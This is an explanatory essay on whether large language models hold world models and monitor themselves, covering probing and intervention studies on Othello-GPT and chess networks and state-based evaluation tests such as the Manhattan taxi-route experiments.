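# Explicit world models and self-monitoring in large language models

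## What would count as a world model, and what as self-monitoring?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software then picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such networks.

Researchers disagree about two capacities that a large language model might have. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, which supports answers to many different questions. Self-monitoring is the network's assessment of its own knowledge, reasoning or internal state. Gaps in the world model might explain why a language model that does well on familiar problems can fail on a new one. Gaps in either capacity might explain hallucination, the production of fluent and plausible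 statements that are false or unsupported by the model's source. But people use both terms loosely, and much of the dispute is about what they mean.

### How a language model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running record at the token's position. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) follow a single token through the network's stack of layers. Each layer reads the token's stream and adds something to it.

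The layers come in pairs. The first, an attention layer, moves information between positions. Each of its "heads" computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, scores every match with a dot product, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the earlier positions' contents to the current stream in proportion to their weights. This is how "bank" comes to stand for a riverbank when "mud" and "fish" are nearby. The second layer, a multi-layer perceptron, works within one position. It combines what attention has brought in and adds associated facts, such as a component for San Francisco in the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last pair, the model converts the final stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

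The facts and procedures are stored in the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and a separate program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its later models. Further training, much of it on human preferences between responses, turns the network into a chatbot. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. While the model answers, only the activations (the numbers passing through the network) and the context (the text it takes as input) change.

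An attention head in the third layer can draw only on what earlier positions had computed by the third layer. A conclusion that first appears near the top of the network therefore cannot reach the lower layers at the next position unless the model writes it down. The written token then enters at the bottom, so every layer can use it. Current models use this route when they produce written reasoning, or a "chain of thought", before an answer.

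### A small-scale model in the head

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his claim that such a model would let the organism "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and so act more safely. Craik thought calculating machines could also parallel outside events. Early AI researchers took up his idea and built the models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could work out whether a pyramid can support a block, but its methods did not work in messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether.

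Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through rewards, later gave the phrase a technical sense. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a large network to compress and predict an agent's environment, then trained a small network to choose actions using the large one. A world model in this sense predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Under the definition in a survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), it needs to represent only what prediction and control depend on, not the whole world.

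Engineers build the world model into a system like that, so nobody has to search for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, stress the contrast with networks that are given no such component. Language models are networks of this second kind, so if one has a world model, it developed through training on text rather than by design.

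A children's game illustrates what would count as a world model. A coin lies under the cup at position A, and the cups at B and C are empty. Someone swaps the cups at A and B, then the cups at B and C, so the coin ends up at C. A world model of this game needs one variable, the coin's current position, and one rule for updating it. When a swap involves that position, the variable changes to the other position in the swap. The same variable can be used to answer many questions, such as which cups are empty or where the coin would go if someone now swapped the cups at A and C. The rule works for any number of swaps.

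Now take a solver with no such variable. It has three rules for games of two swaps:

- If neither swap names the coin's first cup, answer with that cup.
- If one swap names it, answer with its partner in that swap.
- If both swaps name it, answer with its partner in the first, unless the two swaps are identical, in which case answer with the first cup.

These rules give the right cup for seven of the nine possible sequences of two swaps. One of the two failures is the sequence above, where they give B. One more rule fixes both failures: if only the first swap involves the starting cup, answer with the cup that swap didn't move. The solver then scores 100 per cent without tracking anything. With three swaps there are 27 possible sequences, and the rules no longer work.

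A bag of heuristics is a collection of many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers without one consistent representation of the state. Large networks can store enormous numbers of these rules. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, suspects that people also mix heuristics with abstract models, and that our small working memories push us towards the abstract ones. Language models are under less pressure of this kind to use abstract models.

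There are degrees between a bag of heuristics and a full simulation. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table holds only memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can also show what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell concludes that anyone who claims a system has a world model should list the questions the model can answer and estimate the work needed to get the answers out.

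The variables in an explicit world model must also have locations within the model, and we must be able to change one variable without disturbing the rest and use the same variable for different tasks. If we put a button under one of the empty cups, an explicit model has separate entries for the coin and the button, and changing the coin's entry doesn't affect the button's.

Such a model could be stored in the weights, the activations or the text. The weights can hold what is true of every cup game, such as the fact that a coin moves with its cup, but not where the coin is now, because they don't change during the game. The activations can hold the coin's current location, but only as a series of snapshots that later token positions can access through attention and cannot revise. If the language model writes "the coin is now under B", the text stores the state where every layer can use it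 and a person can check it. An experiment that forbids written reasoning therefore tests something different from one that allows it, and failure in one does not imply failure in the other.

### Monitoring and control

The usual vocabulary for self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, as when a student senses that she would recognise a name she cannot recall, or that she has not yet learned a page. Control is the flow from the meta-level to the object level, as when she studies longer, stops trying to recall the name or tries another method. Either can fail without the other, so she may know that she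 has not learned the page and still close the book.

The same division applies to language models. Suppose a model loses track of the coin at the twenty-third of forty swaps. Self-monitoring would be an internal or stated sign that the answer has become unreliable. Metacognitive control would be acting on that sign, by working through the swaps again in writing, asking for the sequence again or declining to answer. A confident wrong answer shows that monitoring or control failed, but not which of the two.

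Because the meta-level holds a model of the object level, self-monitoring is in effect a world model whose world is the system's own processing. If a system controls itself well, that is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't prove that the system has one. A theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 seems to imply that it must, since they read it as proving that a minimal regulator must be a model of what it regulates. However, Li and colleagues point out that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

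Stated confidence offers a simple way to measure self-monitoring, provided we distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer with 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

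Introspection is a stronger notion still, because it requires a model to report an internal state through a process that depends on that state. A model that warns it may have lost track of the coin because forty swaps are a lot has inferred this from the puzzle, and anyone who read the puzzle could have written the same warning. The report depends on the model's state if the warning appears when its internal record has broken down and not otherwise.

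Some ingredients of monitoring exist. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found internal signals for a model's confidence in its knowledge of a person or thing, or in its answer to a question. They describe these as "scattered and isolated checks" without central control. In The Yale Review in 2026, Mitchell still listed the lack of a sense of when to be confident among current systems' failings. Both observations can hold because a signal can be present but have too little influence on what the model writes.

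### Three ways to test

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a given fact from a model's activations. For the cup game, an experimenter runs thousands of games through the model, records the activation vector **x** at some layer after the last swap, and labels each vector with the cup that holds the coin. For each cup, the probe learns a direction **w** and an offset *b* such that **w**·**x** + *b* is high when the coin is under that cup and low otherwise. If, in new games, the coin is nearly always under the cup with the highest of the three scores, the activations contain the coin's position in an easily readable form.

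How much this proves depends on how simple the probe is. If the activations held only a compressed list of the swaps, a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, could learn to play the cup game from that list. Its success would then come from its own training rather than from the language model. Mitchell discounted early results for this reason. Linear probes are far weaker, so they are less likely to do this, but they also need a control. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe fails on the raw input. Statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a language model that contains a map of the world may have done less to build it than it appears.

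A more serious problem is that a network can hold information without using it. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activations are split into two parts, with the world model in one part and the later layers reading only the other. A probe would find the world model even though it plays no part in the answer. Because activations can have thousands of dimensions, some linear probe will often find a simple fact that the network never uses. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the experimenter may have looked for the wrong variable. This happened at first with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

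Causal interventions test whether the model uses the variable that a probe reads. The experimenter overwrites the activations so that the probe reads A instead of C, then lets the model continue. If the model now places the coin under A, lists B and C as empty, and puts the coin under B after a further swap of A and B, its answers depend on that variable. If only the first answer changes, the experimenter has just found what controls the output of one word.

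The best-known intervention is one of the cruder ones. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge, according to Beckmann and Queloz. This proves that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does at ordinary strength. Negative results need care too, because a transformer may write the same information at several layers, so changing it at one layer may have no effect.

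Behavioural tests need no access to a model's internals, so they are often the only option for outsiders studying a closed commercial model. Their weakness, as the nine-sequence solver shows, is that a system can pass without having the ability being tested. Li and colleagues give the example of a look-up table that predicts every next board in noughts and crosses perfectly, though nobody would call it a model of the game. In Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse failed when it could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been responding to cues in the questioner's face. Mitchell also describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific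 diagrams, and then did the task without the diagrams because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

The remedy is to vary the test by adding more swaps, asking other questions, including irrelevant objects or leaving out information. Each variation that a model passes rules out some bag of heuristics. A model may fail because it lacks the competence or because something else, such as confusing wording, keeps it from showing that competence. Psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance for this reason.

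### Where the disagreement lies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, sets the strictest standard. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. He has ordinary software in mind. A chess program keeps a record of which piece stands on which square and updates it after every move, and a database has a place for each person's address. He argues that no one can point to the place in a language model that stores everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates it. He notes that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then made such a move in a game.

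The chess errors are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not track a board reliably. The argument that nobody can point to a data structure representing the world inside a model is weaker. Researchers cannot yet read these systems well, so the structure may be missing or they may lack the tools to find it. Marcus himself accepted Othello-GPT as the one solid case of a world model.

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, said he wants systems that learn world models from sensory input such as video and use them to plan. In July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He grants that language models pass exams and write code. But for "real signals" such as video and industrial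 sensor data, he called them "completely useless, essentially" (French Tech Journal, 2026, *LeCun at RAISE*).

According to Brown University (2026), LeCun also makes the broader claim that almost none of today's agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce text, can predict the outcomes of their actions. This does not follow from the point about video. Text can state every consequence of every action in the cup game, chess or a computer program, so a lack of sensory data cannot be what prevents models from predicting consequences there. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do predict them.

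Mitchell thinks the evidence for world models is mixed and the term is loose. In early 2025 she found some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains, along with signs that those networks relied on bags of heuristics, and no strong evidence of abstract world models in large language models. In The Yale Review in June 2026, she referred to "whatever 'world models,' if any" such systems have, and said they are unlike ours. New achievements have not changed her view much. Discussing an AI solution to a long-open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, she told Quanta Magazine that combining two unexpected ideas was creative, but that nobody could yet see how the system had done it. She is right at least that the term is loose. According to Fortune (2026), Fei-Fei Li of Stanford complained that people apply it to video generators, physics engines and a language model improvising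 a game.

Others think the models' internal workings already settle part of the question. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they find three levels of it. Conceptual understanding connects the many descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge direction does. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps those facts current. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them.

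Their main example of the last is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 gives 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. The network first memorised its examples and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who analysed the network found that it had turned each number *a* into an angle, *a*/113 of a full circle, and added numbers by combining the sines and cosines of their angles. Because angles repeat after a full circle, the sums wrapped around at 113 automatically. With only one circle, answers close to the right one score almost as high, so the network used five circles with different frequencies, and only the right answer scored well on all of them.

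Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in which sound mechanisms run in parallel with shallow ones and sometimes lose to them, and they do not conclude that language models understand as people do. For example, researchers have found a circuit for valid logical inference that other mechanisms override when the premises sound absurd. We therefore cannot tell from good behaviour alone which kind of mechanism produced it. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles a network learned in training from new principles it discovers while answering, and their evidence for understanding concerns those learned in training. The LessWrong essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* takes a sceptical position but reaches a similar view, that language models contain many implicit but fragmented models of the world.

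These people apply different tests. Li and colleagues base their definition on the practice of probing. They say a network contains a world model if some simple function maps its activations onto a simplified state of the world, and they call the model "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on that state. The model need not predict the results of actions. It can be approximate, work alongside heuristics and cover a single domain. They suspect that such local models are the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

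A network could meet all of these conditions in the cup game and still fail Marcus's test. A probe might read the coin's position correctly in 95 per cent of short games, and overwriting that record might change the answer, yet the record might be lost after ten swaps or when the cups are replaced with boxes. It would count as a causal, local world model under Li and colleagues' standard, but not as a world model under Marcus's, because it is neither stable nor persistent. The interpretability standard is stricter in one respect, since it requires the network to have worked out the state itself, whereas Marcus would accept one supplied by a programmer. Marcus's test is stricter about stability and reuse, which determine whether a model can rely on its picture of a new problem, and a successful probe is not enough to pass it.

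## Does a network trained only on game moves represent the board?

Board games are a good test of world models because a program can compute the true position after every move and compare it with the network's internal representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Most later arguments about world models inside language models start from this experiment.

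Othello begins with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C5. You can easily work out which squares are occupied, since no square is listed twice. The colours are much harder to work out, because a disc can flip many times after it is placed and the transcript doesn't record flips.

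### Reading the board and editing it

Othello-GPT has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It started from random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board, that C4 lies next to B4 or that two players took turns. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation. They checked how often the network's top prediction was an illegal move, and trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

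| Error rate (%) | Random games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is illegal | 0.01 | 5.17 | 93.29 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 20.4 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Nonlinear probe, best layer | 1.7 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

Memorising games cannot explain the result in the first row. Li and colleagues trained a new copy of the network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

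The untrained network is the control for the probes. Even random weights pass on some information about earlier moves, so a probe can get about three squares in four right even if the network has learned nothing about the board. The evidence for a learned board is that switching to a nonlinear probe cut the error from 20.4 to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but hardly changed it on the untrained one. If the probe had been working out the board itself from a garbled move list, the error should have fallen somewhat on the untrained network too. This argument isn't conclusive, because training might only have stored the move list in a form the probe could use more easily.

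Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations to match a different board. They took a partial game, picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, then did the same at each later layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

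They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and on these the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I find this the most persuasive number in the paper, because the training games cannot have contained those positions.

### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes failed because they used the labels black, white and empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

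The reason is that a disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Here *m* is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and *t* is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, but a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it cannot compute the product even when the activations encode both. The old figure of 75 per cent is roughly what one would get by knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colour at random.

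The network's coding also lets one set of rules serve both players, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, not on which side is black. People describe the board by colour because that is what they see, so the first linear probes looked for colour, which was the wrong variable.

Knowing the right directions also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for a square to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell, who had been unimpressed by the nonlinear probes, recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove this result.

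A probe can get the colour of many discs right without any information about flips, because a disc that has never flipped still has the colour of the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reran the probes and compared them with a baseline that ignores flips. With black and white labels, a nonlinear probe closed only 45 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so much of its apparent success needed no knowledge of flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap. The evidence that the network represents the board therefore comes much more from the 2023 "mine" and "yours" labels than from the original black and white ones.

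### Chess, and the strength of the players

Random Othello games are unusual training data, but the network trained on championship games had done worse than the one trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few championship games. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, feeding them the game notation one character at a time. The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn.

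A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side, so a probe must choose among 13 labels. Karvonen's linear probes labelled squares correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, against 74.7 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, the probes would get the whole board right only about 77 per cent of the time. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark of 10 million games for comparing how well different network designs track the exact board.

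Karvonen edited the network's representation of the board by finding a piece it was about to move and subtracting that piece's vector from the activations. Of the moves the network then made, 92 per cent were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 41 per cent when he left the activations alone. Part of that gain is easy to get, since a network that merely stops moving one piece will mostly make legal moves. But only 85 per cent of the new moves were legal on the original board, so at least one move in fifteen was legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the deleted pawn's square. The edits were also less precise than in Othello, and deleting one pawn made the other pawns less distinct.

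Unlike random games, the human games had players of different strengths. Strong and weak players continue the same position differently, so estimating their strength helps to predict the next move. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on the random network. Karvonen built a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in weak games from those in strong ones. On boards that began with 20 random moves, adding such a vector raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. One explanation he offers is that the network had been predicting weak moves because a messy opening looks like the work of weak players. The network therefore represented something about the players, who are part of the "world" behind a transcript.

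A newer study of chess is less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks, the best of which made legal moves up to 99.98 per cent of the time, and found that a hostile opponent could get every network to make illegal moves. They also tested whether errors in the represented board caused the illegal moves. One opponent chose its moves to make the board decoded by a probe as inaccurate as possible. In the networks trained on the three large datasets with ordinary next-token prediction, between 81 and 86 per cent of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the decoded board, so the networks made them even though their own record of the board ruled them out.

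Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have no causal role in most of their networks, which I think goes too far. They probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen found the board most readable at layer 6 of an 8-layer network and layer 12 of a 16-layer one. By the last layer, a network has already computed its move and may no longer use the board. Their other main evidence is that the directions that matter for the move are almost perpendicular to those that matter for the probe, but two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would also be almost perpendicular. Editing the middle layers of the same 24 networks would settle whether the boards have a causal role.

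### A board built from local rules

None of this explains how the network computes the board. A person would update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT's lower layers cannot start from the finished board of the previous move. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating move by move would take about as many layers as the game has moves. A game can have 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

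In 2024 a group of student researchers examined the network's individual neurons. They concluded, as Mitchell recounts, that the network combines a great many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the player who just moved.

This is a reasonable guess, because a move at A4 will often have trapped the discs next to it. But if the discs from B4 to E4 all belong to the other player and F4 is empty, the move traps nothing along that line and must have been legal because of another line. The rule still fires and shifts the network's representation of three squares in the wrong direction, so other rules have to outweigh it. The neuron also doesn't help with the same pattern one file over, which needs its own rule.

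Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron they fitted a small decision tree, at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, and checked how well it predicted the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, that move's probability fell far more than when a different pattern, the control, made it legal. But the probability rarely fell close to zero, so other mechanisms evidently support the same moves. Outside the centre of the board, it fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, against 0.76 per cent for the control pattern.

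Most of the neurons that simple decision trees fit well are in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board to work out legal moves. Local rules in these layers are not evidence against a board representation. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, so any correct program has to check lines one by one. Simple trees fit the earlier layers, which build the board, less well.

A board assembled in this way may not count as a world model. Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, the corrections that let ancient astronomers predict the planets, and doubts that it is abstract. She notes that someone who knows Othello could play on a 10×10 board, but this network could not. That test is a bit unfair, since the network has no tokens for the extra squares. A list of local rules also does not by itself show that there is no general method. A short program that loops over every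 square would also look like many small, separate rules if all its checks ran at once on parallel hardware.

Othello-GPT is more than a pure bag of heuristics because its rules for updating the board feed into a common record of the board, which later layers read. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that this record also has some internal order. They could describe it with one vector per square, one vector per kind of content and a matrix that binds them together, rather than with 192 unrelated directions (64 squares times three contents). Edits made through this description left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The compression was modest, however, as the description still used 52 dimensions for 64 squares.

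The network's record of the board can also serve more than one set of rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs vanish instead of flipping. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. In another test, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The two sets of board directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but rotating one set onto the other raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random sets after the same treatment. This is the closest result so far to reusing the board for a different task, though neither game was new to the networks, each of which had trained on 20 million sequences of both games.

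By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, Othello-GPT has a world model, and it comes close to an explicit one because we can locate its variables and change them separately. But the way it updates them looks much more like a bag of heuristics. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board, which suggests a shortcut that avoids the full position. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. Unlike a program with the right update rule, the network gives more total probability to illegal moves as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58 (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

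### What carries over to models trained on text

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) treats the Othello and chess results as key support for the claim that large language models build world models in their activations. These results do refute one argument, that training on the next token can only produce a store of surface correlations. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next token, yet it came to represent colours that its input never mentions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them picked up the layout of the board.

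But that finding shows what such models can learn from Othello transcripts, and ordinary text is much harder to learn from. A list of moves fixes the position completely, while a news story or a conversation leaves out most of the situation it describes. Othello-GPT could also use all of its 25 million weights to model one small world, and its random training games covered that world broadly, whereas people write a great deal about some subjects and very little about others. A model trained on ordinary text is more like the copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, for which even the best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. Karvonen's results suggest that more data of the same kind can fix this, so we might expect language models to have good internal models of subjects that text covers as thoroughly as Lichess covers chess, and poorer ones of other subjects.

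It also isn't settled why a representation of the board forms. One suggestion is that a network stores information at one position because later positions will need it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this with a "myopic" Othello network, whose training did not reward storing information for later positions. Its activations represented the board much more weakly. However, the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so poor training may explain the weaker representation. If the suggestion is right, it applies to text too, because ordinary language models' training is not myopic.

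The largest gap is in whether models use what they represent. Editing the board in Othello-GPT's activations changes its moves, so we know that the network relies on it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave general-purpose language models a walk through a hidden grid in which each point was named after a fruit, then asked which fruit was two steps to the right of another. Probes could recover which fruits were neighbours, but the models answered poorly. Up to 32 worked examples from other grids improved their answers without making the map easier to recover. The examples changed where the map was in the activations and made the answers depend on it more, since erasing it did more damage when the examples were present.

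## Can a model predict well and still have the wrong model of the world?

Othello-GPT nearly always predicts a legal move, but that alone is poor evidence that it represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why with a simplified Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

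The random player does well because different positions mostly allow the same moves. For one pair of small boards, Vafa and colleagues counted about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that are legal on both. They also prove that a model has the right world model if it identifies exactly which next tokens are legal after every possible history. But a model that is nearly always right about the next token may still have a badly wrong world model.

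### Same state, same future

A better test comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. It applies to finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states and a fixed rule for how each token changes the state. Let *L* be the set of legal sequences. Two histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation *x*,

*s*₁*x* ∈ *L* ⟺ *s*₂*x* ∈ *L*.

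Two histories are equivalent if whatever may follow one may also follow the other. By the theorem, the smallest machine for *L* has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. We can therefore test a model's states without looking inside it, by comparing the continuations it allows after different histories.

For example, a travel card might hold at most two rides. The token R uses a ride, and F refills the card to two. The card starts full and has three states (2, 1 and 0 rides left), and the only illegal move is R at 0. The histories FFF and RRF both end with a full card, so they are equivalent. States 2 and 1 both allow either token next, so testing single tokens can't distinguish them. The continuation RR can, because it is legal from 2 but illegal from 1.

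Two faulty models of the card both score perfectly on the usual next-token test, which checks whether the top prediction is legal. The blind model ignores the history and always gives F a probability of 51 per cent and R 49 per cent. It passes because F is always legal. The miscounting model keeps track of the rides but treats F as adding one ride instead of filling the card. It passes because it never allows more rides than the card actually holds.

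Vafa and colleagues use two measures to detect these faults. Sequence compression measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction measures whether it correctly separates histories that lead to different states. The researchers score distinction using separators, the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. On the card, the only separator between states 2 and 1 is RR, and the only one between either of them and state 0 is R. Recall is the share of true separators that the model also uses, and precision is the share of the model's separators that are true.

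Seven histories of three tokens are legal. Four end at state 2 (FFF, RFF, FRF and RRF), two at state 1 (FFR and RFR) and one at state 0 (FRR). After RRF, the miscounting model counts one ride on the card instead of two. State 2 has six pairs of histories, and the three that include RRF fail the compression test, so state 2 scores 0.5. The single pair at state 1 passes, so the average over these two states is 0.75.

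For distinction, a history at state 2 can be paired with one at state 1 in eight ways, and the model fails on the two pairs that include RRF. Recall is therefore 0.75 for these two states and 1 for the other two pairs of states, an average of 0.92. The model also separates a full card from an empty one by R, which is right, and by FRR, which is wrong because filling an empty card pays for two rides. Among continuations of up to three tokens, its precision for that pair is 0.5.

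| Model of the card | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Miscounting | 100% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Correct | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The blind model has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, so neither measure is enough on its own. A real network gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. They counted a token as allowed if its probability was above 1 per cent.

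### Taxi rides in Manhattan

They then applied the measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state is the current intersection and the destination. They used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides to write out routes as compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The last two had 1.5 billion weights.

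| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

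On trips that were not in the training data, 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, but its compression score of 0.10 and its response to detours suggest that it had not learned the map. To create detours, the experimenters gave each of the network's directions a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes of that length would include at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

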